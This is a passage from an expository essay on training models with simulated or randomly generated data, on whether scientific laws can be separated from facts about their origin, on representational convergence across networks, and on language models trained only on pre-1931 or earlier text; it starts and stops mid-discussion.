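Wan's advantage came from its earlier training on other videos, but there is no video of a world that nobody has observed. Designers can instead train a learner on invented worlds, which are simulated or randomly generated sources of data that don't copy any real dataset. Researchers have tried this with tables, text and robots, and in each case some of what the learner picked up was useful in the real world.

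### Tables that describe nothing

Suppose a hospital has a table of 500 patients that shows who recovered, and it wants to predict recovery for 50 new patients. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe TabPFN, a neural network that makes such predictions. It saw no real tables in training. The researchers wrote a generator that invents them in these steps:

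1. Choose the size of the table and other overall settings at random.
2. Draw a random causal diagram, a set of nodes joined by arrows from causes to effects, with no loops.
3. Give each arrow a random rule for computing the effect. The rule may be a small neural network with random settings, a decision tree or a way of sorting values into categories. Add some noise.
4. For each row, put random numbers into the nodes that have no causes, then follow the arrows to compute the rest.
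5. Pick some nodes at random as the visible columns and another as the column to predict. The other nodes stay hidden.
6. Make the table messier, for instance by distorting a column's scale, rounding its values or deleting entries.

In a small diagram, a hidden node A might affect both B and C. If the table includes B but not C, the network can often predict C from B, even though B does not cause C.

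Training gives the network invented tables with some of the answers missing, and adjusts its settings so that it assigns the true answers a higher probability. This took about 100 million tables and two weeks on eight graphics cards, after which the settings stay fixed. A user gives the network a real table, including the rows with known answers, and it fills in the missing answers in a single pass.

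### Why the generator acts as a prior

Müller, Reuter and colleagues explain in *Position* (2025) why this training produces approximately Bayesian predictions. In the example of the string 01010101, Anna put the prior odds of alternation against coin tosses at 1 to 16. A generator that follows her odds might produce 256 alternating strings and 4,096 from a fair coin. All the alternating strings begin with 01010101, and so do about 16 of the coin-toss strings. The ninth bit is 0 in all 256 alternating strings and in about 8 of the 16 others, so it is 0 in about 264 of the 272, or 97%.

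In training, the network pays a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the true answer. If a share f of the strings continue with 0 and the network gives 0 a probability of q, its average penalty is

−f × log q − (1 − f) × log(1 − q)

This is smallest when q equals f. The best answer is therefore 97%, the figure Anna got from Bayes' theorem, although nobody programmed the theorem into the network. If the generator follows Boris's odds instead, the best answer is 53%.

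The same reasoning holds for whole tables. The average penalty equals a constant plus the average difference between the network's predictions and those of a perfect Bayesian whose prior is the generator. The difference here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two agree. Training can't change the constant, so reducing the penalty moves the network's predictions towards the Bayesian ones.

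This greatly widens the choice of priors. Designers only need to be able to draw examples from a prior, whereas older methods usually require them to calculate the probability of the data under each hypothesis. That calculation would be infeasible for random causal diagrams with hidden nodes. But the network returns a prediction without the diagram behind it, so users cannot see which explanation it gives the most weight. The argument also applies only to an average over invented tables, so it gives no guarantee for a real table unlike any that the generator is likely to make.

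### How well TabPFN predicts real tables

Hollmann's group tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. The strongest established competitor was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. The researchers scaled the scores so that the worst method on each dataset got 0 and the best got 1:

| Task | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting categories, default settings | 0.939 | 0.752 |
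| Predicting categories, tuned settings | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Predicting numbers, default settings | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Predicting numbers, tuned settings | 0.968 | 0.875 |

This scale can make small differences in accuracy look large, but TabPFN won on most of the datasets. With half the training rows, it did as well as CatBoost with all of them. It took an average of 2.8 seconds to predict categories and still beat competitors that had four hours to tune their settings. That comparison leaves out TabPFN's two weeks of training, which its developers have to do only once.

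TabPFN can also predict a whole distribution. Given the positions of 1,000 photons in a double-slit experiment, it predicted the pattern of light on the screen. The network had no theory of waves, so it was matching the shape of the data. It rescales every column first, so switching from metres to feet makes no difference. It learned from invented tables how to find structure without using the meaning of the columns.

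Later versions raised the limit on table size from 10,000 rows to 100,000 with *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) and to a million with *TabPFN-3* (2026). *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the newest family of models ranks first on seven benchmarks, ahead of 88 other entries on one of them, but these figures come from the developer, Prior Labs. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reaches a less favourable conclusion on medical data.

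Prior Labs also found that carefully tuned conventional networks still did best on very large tables, and on tables where the rows to predict come from a later period or a different group than the training rows, such as a new hospital. TabPFN matched them on the later-period and new-group tables with up to 100,000 rows.

### Learning from random programs

TabPFN's generator makes only tables. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried a far broader source, the output of random computer programs. They wanted a network that approximates the universal prior. Each program used a language with seven instructions and ran for at most 1,000 steps, and they trained networks to predict the next symbol of the output.

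By the argument about Anna, a perfectly trained network would predict like a Bayesian whose prior covers only this restricted set of programs. It would lack the full universal prior's guarantees, and Young notes that no computable approximation can keep them.

The researchers then tested the networks on 15 unfamiliar tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. They report only "a small increase in accuracy" from the transformers. A random program could in principle print a game of chess or a play by Shakespeare, but the chance of drawing a program that does so is negligible. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that human writing has the advantage of being close to the tasks people want done.

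They also found that drawing instructions with unequal probabilities produced 137 times as many interesting programs. They proved that the resulting prior is still universal and equals the ordinary universal prior on some other machine. Choosing which programs to favour is therefore another way of choosing a reference machine.

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) used random neural networks instead of random programs. A string of random characters contains nothing to learn. Passing it through a network with random settings produces output that is less random and more structured, because some characters and combinations now recur. Passing that output through another random network adds more structure.

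Bloem generated about 20 million strings this way and trained a transformer to predict them. Nearly every string in a training batch came from a different random network, so memorising one string's patterns did little to help predict the next. The transformer could benefit only from learning patterns that hold for most strings, such as the tendency of a character that has been common so far to stay common.

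He then tested the transformer on real data without further training. Random guessing among its 256 characters would take 8 bits per character, and the transformer needed fewer on every test. He also compared it with a stronger baseline, a Markov model that predicts by counting what has followed the last few characters earlier in the same passage. The transformer did not beat the Markov model on most of the artificial tests, but did substantially better on real data such as Wikipedia and program code. It also failed to master some very simple rules, such as one in which each group of six random bits was followed by the same six in reverse order. A perfect predictor would need only half a bit per character on that test.

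When Bloem then trained the transformer on Wikipedia or the source code of Linux, it reached a similar final accuracy to an untrained one, about a million examples sooner. But the 20 million invented strings required far more training than they saved. Bloem responds that one pretrained network could serve many tasks, so the initial training would not have to be repeated for each.

Bloem argues that Wolpert's theorem, which seems to rule out any such all-purpose training, does not apply if a computer program with some random input could have generated the data. Hardly anyone would object to that assumption, but it guarantees little about a short file. Bloem's theorem compares the invented data with a universal machine limited to n steps, and the constant in the comparison gets exponentially worse as n grows. Bloem says that calling what he built "universal" is a slight overstatement.

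### From cellular automata to English

Other researchers train language models briefly on invented data before ordinary training on text. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) start with a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. A small random neural network determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Every sequence of grids has its own rule, so the language model must infer that rule from earlier grids to predict the next one well.

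After 164 million tokens of this, the researchers discarded the layers that link the model to particular symbols, kept the rest and trained it on ordinary data. They compared it with a model that had no warm-up:

| Measure | No warm-up | Automata first |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on text, code and mathematics | Baseline | 4–6% lower |
| Speed of reaching the baseline's final perplexity | Baseline | 1.3–1.6 times as fast |
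| School mathematics problems, 32 attempts each | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks, 4 attempts each | 25.9% | 36.5% |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The gain on a set of programming problems was too small to rule out chance.

Training first on the automata even worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Both models then trained on billions of tokens of text, so a little more text beforehand could add only a little, whereas training on the automata was a different kind of practice. The result does not mean that automata teach more about language than text does.

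Lee and colleagues traced most of the benefit to the attention layers, which let a model look back at earlier tokens. Resetting those layers after the warm-up hurt performance the most. Resetting some of the other layers, which seem to store details of the automata, improved results on web text. The warmed-up models also had 22 times as many attention units that search for earlier occurrences of the current pattern as models with random settings. The models mainly carried over a tendency to search the context for a rule, and they still had to learn English from English text.

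In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) got similar reductions in training data by using other simple algorithms to generate invented data. The invented data made up only 0.1–0.3% of the training. To reach the same accuracy, the models then needed 55% of the usual natural language, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. Their largest models had 1.3 billion parameters, and Lee's had 3 billion. Neither group tested the method at the scale of leading commercial models.

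### Making reality one more variant

Robot designers train controllers in invented worlds because real practice is slow and breaks things. A controller that trains in only one simulated world may come to depend on that simulation's errors, so domain randomisation changes the details on every run. The floor may be slippery in one run and rough in the next, and the motors may be weak or strong. If the variants are diverse enough, the real world should fall within the range of conditions the controller has trained on.

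Tobin and colleagues described the method in 2017, and OpenAI later used it to train a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. *ClutterDexGrasp* (2025), on robots that pick objects out of clutter, still cites both. Today's ranges can be very wide. For example, *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) multiplies the stiffness and damping of a robot's joints by a factor of 0.3 to 3. *ADEPT* (2026) automatically widens some of its ranges as the robot succeeds more often, so training starts with easy worlds and gets harder.

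*DexSim2Real* (2026) trained controllers for six robot-hand tasks without real-world demonstrations. It reports an average success rate of 78.2% on the real robot, with a gap of 8.3% between simulation and reality. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found low success rates on real robots after training without randomisation. The best results came from varying background, lighting, clutter, table height and camera position together.

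The usual method trains the controller on one variant at a time. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, instead simulate a set of variants together, as few as ten, so that each action has to work reasonably well in all of them. They tested this on catching, where the robot has little time to find out which kind of world it is in. They report reliable transfer to the real robot with no further training.

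### A floor outside the range

The weak point is the word "enough". Imagine that a designer trains a delivery robot in simulated buildings where the floor's coefficient of friction is 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, each equally often. The real floor is wet, and its friction is 0.2. The robot can measure friction by braking, with a typical error of 0.1, and its first four readings average exactly 0.2. A second designer used ten values from 0.1 to 1.0. Bayes' theorem gives these posteriors:

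| Friction | Narrow generator | Wide generator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 10.6% |
| 0.2 (true) | 0 | 78.7% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 10.6% |
| 0.4 | 99.995% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 or more | 0.005% | Almost 0 |

The robot from the narrow generator is almost certain of a value twice the true one. At 2 metres per second it expects to stop within 0.51 metres, but it will slide 1.02 metres. More readings would only make it more certain, because 0.4 is the closest value to the true one that it considers possible. The robot from the wide generator is less certain, but its estimate is mostly right.

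The readings do give reason for doubt, because if friction were 0.4, four readings would average 0.2 or less only about once in 30,000 times. But the posterior only compares hypotheses with one another. It does not show that all of them fit badly, so someone has to check the fit separately.

A trained network might not even settle on 0.4. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025) explains that when the generator is wrong, real data fall outside what the network was trained on, and that the problem gets worse as the invented data become less realistic. Training never determined what the network should do with such data. The paper's networks still coped with real datasets that differed somewhat from the invented ones. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) describes a network that estimates how far hidden causes could distort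 a result, and warns that a poorly matched generator can make the limits the network gives unreliable.

Extra width does little harm by comparison. If the real friction were 0.6, the wide generator would give it a prior of 1/10 instead of 1/5, a difference that one bit of evidence would make up. *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) likewise concludes that an overly broad generator is safer than one that looks right to a person but is slightly off. Adding more distortion to its invented data made its networks more robust on real data.

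*Simulation-based Inference for Cardiovascular Models* (2023), which simulates patients from a healthy population, argues that a wrong prior hardly matters if it covers the real population or if the data are very informative. But the wet floor example shows that informative data can't make up for a value missing from the prior.

### What the designers have to know

Widening the range of friction values solves the wet-floor problem because friction was already one of the simulator's variables. If the real floor slopes, or if something sticky makes the resistance grow with speed, no range of values can describe it correctly. The invented worlds have to share the relevant structure with the real one, and the designers have to know or guess which structure is relevant.

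Small differences in the structure of an invented task can affect how much a model gains from it. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), small language models practised keeping track of a stack, a list where the last item added is the first to come out, before training on text. This practice took as little as 1% of the training tokens and improved scores on questions that need several steps of reasoning by up to 3.9 points. A queue, where the first item added comes out first, did not produce the same gains. Sentences contain clauses within clauses, which gave some reason to expect that stacks would help, but it took tests on real language to establish it. The stack task was much less effective when mixed into the text, and it gave no benefit when added afterwards.

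Lee's group found that the best automata to train on first depend on the data that follows. Ordinary compression shrinks their web text to 60–70% of its size and their program code to 32%. Web text benefited most from automata whose output compresses to more than half its size, and code from automata whose output compresses to 30–40%. A designer needs a sample of the target data to choose automata this way.

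TabPFN's designers also learned from real data, although the network did not. Hollmann's group chose the generator's settings to cover what they expected in real tables. After benchmarks showed that such models did badly on tables with new groups, very many columns or very many categories, Prior Labs tuned the generator towards those cases. In robotics, *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ranges chosen for "broad coverage of plausible variations", and its developers aligned the simulated camera with pictures from the real one. *DexSim2Real* guides the randomisation with large pretrained models, which bring in knowledge of the real world. Anyone raising an AI in a simulated society would face the same choices.

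Designers who have never observed the target world have to rely on more general assumptions, such as that some program could have produced the data. Grau-Moya's and Bloem's generators rest on roughly this assumption, and their gains were modest. TabPFN's generator builds in much more, including the assumption that a few variables affect one another through fairly simple rules, and its gains were larger. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the pattern is what one would expect if much of the gain comes from the designers' knowledge.

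That knowledge can include origin facts, such as the strength of the Earth's gravity if a designer uses it in every simulated world. A designer who varies gravity widely between worlds passes on much less, and the learner has to measure gravity on arrival.

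## Can scientific knowledge be stated without the facts of its origin?

Simulator designers can vary gravity from one invented world to the next because physicists have already stated the law of gravity without reference to the planet where they discovered it. We can also ask whether the rest of science can be stated as independently of its origin. This question is about knowledge itself, so it applies to a printed textbook as much as to a trained learner.

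### Laws and initial conditions

Physicists predict the path of a falling apple from a law and some initial conditions. If the apple starts at height h with upward speed v, its height after t seconds is

h + vt − ½gt²

The formula is the law, and h and v are the initial conditions. Someone who knows only the law can work out the path of any apple near the ground from its initial conditions, but does not know where any apple is.

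In the formula for falling apples, g is a constant, but its value is a local fact about the planet. Newton's deeper law about masses gives it as GM/R², where M and R are the planet's mass and radius.

Which facts count as laws and which as facts of origin depends on the theory. In 1596 Kepler argued that geometry fixed the number and spacing of the planets. Astronomers now attribute both to the way one cloud of gas and dust happened to collapse. Some physicists suspect that even the mass of the electron varies between distant regions of a larger universe. If they are right, its value here is a local fact, like the strength of gravity at Earth's surface. Any list of laws may therefore include some that a later theory will reclassify as facts of origin.

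A statement can also be general in form and still describe where its author lives. "Any planet with a mass of 5.97 × 10²⁴ kg and a radius of 6,371 km has a surface gravity of 9.8 m/s²" names no place and holds everywhere, but hardly anyone would choose those numbers as an example unless they lived on such a planet. Deleting every proper name from a textbook would not remove this kind of information about its origin.

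### Knowing everything except which one you are

Some facts about origin can't be stated without an indexical, a word such as "I", "here" or "now" whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagined two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither god knows which of the two he is.

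Lewis treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The gods already know which possible world is theirs, so they can learn nothing from another proposition. Each still lacks the answer to one yes-or-no question, which no encyclopedia of their world contains.

In the same year, Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* described how he followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, who turned out to be Perry himself. He had believed all along that this shopper was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". He also imagined two lost campers who trust the same guidebook and could mark exactly the same sentences in it as true, yet still disagree about where they are.

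Removing indexicals from a body of knowledge is not the same as removing particular facts, since the gods know every particular fact as well as every law. A book can describe the Earth for a thousand pages without using "here", and a learner could know the whole book without knowing that the learner itself was built on Earth.

Lewis borrows another of Perry's cases to show how someone can close this gap. Rudolf Lingens has lost his memory and is wandering around the Stanford library, where he reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the building. The books help him only because he can also see his surroundings and match them to a description.

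Some philosophers see such cases as just instances of Frege's puzzle, in which someone knows that the morning star is bright but doubts that the evening star is, although both are Venus. In *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, Torre and Weber (2019) reply that objective information can solve Frege's puzzle but not Perry's. An astronomer can tell the doubter that the two stars are one planet, whereas the gods have no such fact left to learn. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) still maintains that there are, at least in the sense he intended.

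Lewis goes further and analyses all belief as belief about oneself. On his view, to believe that momentum is conserved is to believe that one lives in a world where it is. A textbook can report that momentum is conserved where its authors live, but a learner in an unfamiliar world must also assume that it lives in such a world, and it might be inside a simulator that follows other rules.

### A dozen textbook statements

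One way to measure how much origin a statement carries is to ask what a scientist on a planet of another star could check at home. In this table, the amount of origin increases roughly from top to bottom:

| Statement | What the distant scientist could check | What comes from the origin |
|---|---|---|
| The total momentum of an isolated system stays the same | All of it | Only the language |
| Boyle's law: halving a gas's volume at a fixed temperature doubles its pressure | All of it, for thin gases | The name (French textbooks credit Mariotte) |
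| Populations change when inherited differences affect reproduction | All of it, if anything there reproduces | The examples that support it |
| Light travels at 299,792,458 metres per second | That the speed is constant | The metre and second, originally fractions of the Earth's size and day |
| A kilogram is the mass of a metal cylinder near Paris (until 2019) | Ratios between masses | The cylinder |
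| The periodic table | The order of the elements and their recurring properties | The layout, and names such as francium |
| Water boils at 100 °C | That each pressure has its own boiling point | Air pressure at the Earth's sea level, and the scale |
| The atomic weight of argon is 39.95 | The mass of each type of argon atom | The Earth's mixture, mostly from the decay of potassium |
| Objects fall at 9.8 m/s² | GM/R² | The Earth's mass and radius |
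| In the genetic code, AUG stands for methionine | The chemistry of the molecules | The code that life on Earth inherited |
| Continents ride on moving plates | How hot rock flows | The Earth's plates and their history |
| The last large dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago | How to date rocks | The event, and "ago", which is an indexical |

Physicists can remove names and units without changing any prediction. For example, they can give speeds as fractions of the speed of light and masses as multiples of the electron's. But scientific knowledge can keep traces of its origin even after a careful rewrite. Since 2019 the definition of the kilogram has fixed Planck's constant, a constant of quantum physics, at 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The definition no longer mentions the metal cylinder that used to define the kilogram, but metrologists chose those digits so that the new kilogram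 would match the cylinder's mass.

In the genetic code, each of 64 triplets of chemical letters stands for one of 20 amino acids or for "stop", which allows 21⁶⁴, or about 4 × 10⁸⁴, possible tables. Specifying one takes up to 281 bits. Chemistry may favour some tables, since similar triplets often stand for similar amino acids, which limits the damage from copying errors. But it does not seem to fix the whole table, because a few triplets have different meanings in human mitochondria than in the rest of the cell. A learner could understand heredity in general without the table, but it could not work out which amino acids a gene specifies.

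Physics can be stated without the facts of its origin more easily than biology or geology can, because physicists look for results that anyone can reproduce anywhere, whereas much of biology and geology is the history of one planet. Without facts about the Earth, only the physics and chemistry of rock would remain of geology. But biology also includes general principles, such as natural selection, which could operate on any planet with life, and the physical sciences include local facts, such as those in a star catalogue.

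### What disappears along with the origin

Suppose an editor cuts a textbook down to laws that hold anywhere, removing all names, dates and places. The laws still give the same predictions, but the book no longer contains the evidence for them, which consisted of particular observations.

Discarding the records of the evidence for a law does no harm at first. Suppose a learner starts with even odds on the law and sees ten independent experiments, each favouring it by 2 to 1. Its odds are now 1,024 to 1, and it can predict just as well without the records. Then it hears that one make of thermometer gave false readings. The odds should return to even if all ten experiments used that thermometer, but fall only to 256 to 1 if two did. Without the records, the learner cannot tell which correction to make. It might also come across a report of one of the ten experiments and count the same evidence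 twice.

A law's tested range can be kept without the facts of its origin if somebody states it in general terms. For example, a textbook can say that the simplified pendulum equation works only for small swings, without mentioning any actual pendulum. But scientists can state only the limits they know about. In 1850 a physicist would have written down Newton's laws of motion with no limit on speed. A record of the tests would have shown that the laws had been tested only at speeds far below that of light, since even Mercury, the fastest planet, moves at less than a thousandth of that speed.

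The reasons for choosing a concept are historical too. Descartes measured the quantity of motion as size times speed and ignored direction. If two 1-kilogram lumps of clay collide head-on at 3 metres per second and stick together, mass times speed adds up to 6 before the collision and 0 afterwards. Momentum gives opposite directions opposite signs, so its total is 0 both before and after. A learner that has only the finished concept does not know which alternatives failed. Goodman preferred "green" to "grue" solely because people had used "green" in far more predictions, so a learner without a record of that use would lack his justification.

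### Knowledge or testimony?

A law can plausibly count as knowledge even without its evidence. Most people know that the Earth goes round the Sun but could not give the evidence for it. A mathematician who once checked a proof and has forgotten it still knows the theorem. Many philosophers count a true belief as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot describe that process. By that standard, a learner knows its laws if they came from careful experiments.

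The case against is that the learner did none of the experiments and has forgotten none of them. It is in the position of someone who finds an unsigned note. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely candidate laws, and the note's author names the true one with probability r and otherwise picks a false one at random. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the named law is true is

(1/1,000 × r) ÷ (1/1,000 × r + 999/1,000 × (1 − r)/999) = r

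The learner should trust the law exactly as much as it trusts the law's author, but the editor has removed all the information the learner could have used to judge that author.

Even so, the note is very useful to a learner that can run a test. If r is one half, the note raises the probability of the named law from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. If the law then passes a test that a false law would pass only once in 1,000 times, the odds become 1,000 to 1. The note and the test each multiplied the odds by about 1,000, and the learner now has its own evidence for the law.

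This makes the dispute less important for physics than for history. A scientist on another planet could test most of the laws that remain after the editing, so a learner that can experiment needs their original evidence least. It could never check the date of the dinosaurs' extinction from there, so it would always have to rely on testimony for that. A learner with only a fixed file may have no way to test even the laws.

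### Do two learners find the same theory?

If the world alone determined which concepts work, learners with different histories would end up with the same ones. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) tested a limited version of this idea by training many copies of a small network on simulated mechanical systems, such as a weight on a spring, a pendulum and an orbit. The copies differed only in their random starting settings.

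For each system, the network learns a function S of position x and velocity y. A final layer shared by all the systems then predicts the acceleration from 172 terms. These are four basic quantities (x, y and the two slopes of S), 24 products of these with measures of how S curves, and 144 products with two such measures. The networks can therefore learn their own equations of motion, within the limits of these terms.

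Physicists have two standard equations of this kind. One uses the Hamiltonian, which is usually kinetic energy plus potential energy, and the other uses the Lagrangian, which is usually kinetic energy minus potential energy. For a spring with a mass and stiffness of 1, these are

H = ½y² + ½x² and L = ½y² − ½x²

Each has its own rule for calculating acceleration, and both rules give −x, so no measurement of the spring can favour one over the other.

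Fu and colleagues first trained 50 copies on each system separately. The copies gave very different weights to individual terms, but the main pattern in their final layers was strongly correlated across most of them. The researchers then trained 1,000 copies on a growing list of systems. With only the spring and the pendulum, over 90% of the copies learned a function that resembled the Hamiltonian. After orbits and more complicated systems joined the list, they shifted towards the Lagrangian. The next table shows how well each theory matched the copies that predicted accurately, where 1 is a perfect match:

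| System | Lagrangian | Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|
| Spring with relativistic motion | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| First invented system | 0.9835 | 0.8205 |
| Second invented system | 0.9306 | 0.8734 |
| Double pendulum | 0.9712 | 0.7317 |

Fu and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title, but their choice of encoding helped determine which theory the networks favored. The Hamiltonian rule needs momentum, and they supplied velocity, which is not proportional to momentum in the relativistic systems. They acknowledge that this makes the shift to the Lagrangian unsurprising. The form of a network's theory can also depend partly on the order of its training, even when the design and data are the same. The network they examined most closely had started with the spring, where the acceleration is just −x, and it still relied on terms containing x after learning three more systems. When the researchers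 began with harder systems, the networks put more emphasis on other terms.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much broader proposal that as networks grow and master more tasks, their representations converge on "a shared statistical model of reality", whether they learn from pictures or text. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input. The paper compares training data to the shadows in Plato's allegory, in which prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of real things.

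They prove convergence for an idealised world of separate events, in which every instrument records each event as its own distinct symbol. Some common training methods push the similarity of two inputs a and b towards

log (P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b)))

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together. If snow appears in 10% of scenes, sledges in 5% and both in 4%, the ratio is 0.04 ÷ 0.005 = 8. One-to-one recording leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a camera and a writer would lead to the same similarities. The proof does not cover instruments that lose information. Huh and colleagues admit that words may not convey a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

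To test the hypothesis on real networks, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly. For its caption, they found the ten others that a language model represented most similarly. They then measured the share of items that appeared on both lists. Better language models overlapped more with vision networks, but the share reached only 0.16, or fewer than two items in ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. They leave open whether 0.16 is strong or weak alignment.

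Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some other similarity measures rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Longer lists of numbers produce more accidental similarity, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. The researchers shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions to measure the similarity produced by chance alone, and reset the zero of each measure accordingly. After this correction, across 204 pairs of networks, the correlation between language ability and one measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between language ability and overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

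Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question even the agreement about neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, both networks may match a car with the only other car. In a much larger one, the vision network can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. The overlap collapsed when the researchers enlarged the collection:

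| Size of the collection | Overlap of the nearest neighbour | Overlap of the ten nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 when the collection was enlarged in the same way, so the larger collection does not explain the collapse in agreement between vision and language. That agreement held steady only when the neighbourhood grew too, to 1% of the collection. Ten items out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues think that both earlier papers had measured agreement on broad categories. They also tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, higher scores on reasoning tests no longer came with better alignment with vision, although the trend partly continued on two tests of ordinary language.

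Even if the representations aligned, that would not settle what they are about. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers do not agree on what the networks are supposed to converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), measures of correlation cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If something inside a network responds to horses and also to cows at dusk, it might stand for "horse" or for "horse or cow at dusk", and the correlations fit both. The unlabelled thermometer file posed the same problem, because it could equally have described a reservoir.

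The histories of these networks also differ little. People took the pictures and wrote the text, and Koepke and colleagues would expect the broad agreement from overlapping internet data alone. Huh and colleagues report that a map of colours close to the one people perceive can be derived either from which colours occur together in photographs or from which colour words occur together in text. But human eyes have three types of colour receptor, and engineers design cameras to suit them, so the agreement may come from the human eye as much as from the world. A stricter test would compare these networks with some trained on images from cameras built like a bee's eye, which responds to ultraviolet light.

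## Can a trained model keep general science and lose particular facts?

Nobody can delete names, dates and places from a neural network the way an editor crosses them out of a textbook, because training spreads each fact over many adjustable numbers that also serve other purposes. Researchers have instead tried keeping facts out of the training text, suppressing them after training, cutting them out of the finished network, and moving them into a separate store. Most of these researchers had practical aims such as safety, privacy or saving memory on a phone, so their results are only indirect evidence of whether a model can lose its origin facts and keep its science.

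### Models that stop at a date

The surest way to keep a fact out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a language model trained only on English text from before 1931. They call such models "vintage". Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used a 1913 cutoff for their model, TypewriterLM. The model card for *GPT-1905* gives a cutoff just before Einstein's 1905 papers. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents Polish models limited to text from before 1918 and also lists Ranke-4B, a family of models with several cutoffs.

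| Model | Cutoff | Tokens in the collection | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | End of 1930 | 260 billion | 13 billion |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 80 billion | 4 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 54 billion | 7.24 billion |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | About 40 billion | 3.29 billion |

*TimeCapsule* (2026) goes back further, with 89.63 gigabytes of scanned books from 1800 to 1875, a period that ends just before the telephone, practical electric light and the petrol car. All these models start from random weights. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) excludes modern models fine-tuned on old books, because they have already learned what came later.

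It is hard to keep text written after the cutoff date out of a model's training data. Old books can contain modern introductions and library stamps. Catalogues may date a journal by its first issue, so a series that began before 1913 can bring in volumes from decades later. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's answers to this dating error, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. An early version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the full version can also give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. The standard version of GPT-1900, a relative of GPT-1905, was trained on some text from after 1900, so its developer trained a cleaner version, which the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes.

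To measure the leaks, Luo and colleagues asked several models about 1,744 historical events. These are the shares of events about which each model could add something correct to the description in the question:

| Model | Events before its cutoff | Events after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, after chat training | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| talkie, before chat training | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, best at recalling dates | 20.3% | 0.6% |
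| GPT-1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM (1800–1875) | 0.5% | 0.0% |

A model that recalls few facts from its own period will not recall many leaked ones either, so the last column is less reassuring than it looks. Chat training raised both of talkie's figures. It used ratings and conversations from Anthropic's Claude models, so it may have added some later facts as well as making the model better at reporting those it already had.

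### How much ability does a vintage model keep?

Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design and amount of computation, but trained it on text from the web. The twin did better on average, but leaving out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on language understanding and work with numbers.

Part of the remaining gap may come from errors in the training text. All of it came from scanned pages converted to text by optical character recognition (OCR) software, which makes many errors with old print. In controlled tests, a model trained on ordinary OCR text achieved 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

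The style of the questions matters as well. HellaSwag is a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene from four options. Luo and colleagues selected questions about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, then had a modern model rewrite 2,048 of them in the prose of around 1800:

| Model | Original test | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, before chat training | 49.8% | 52.3% |
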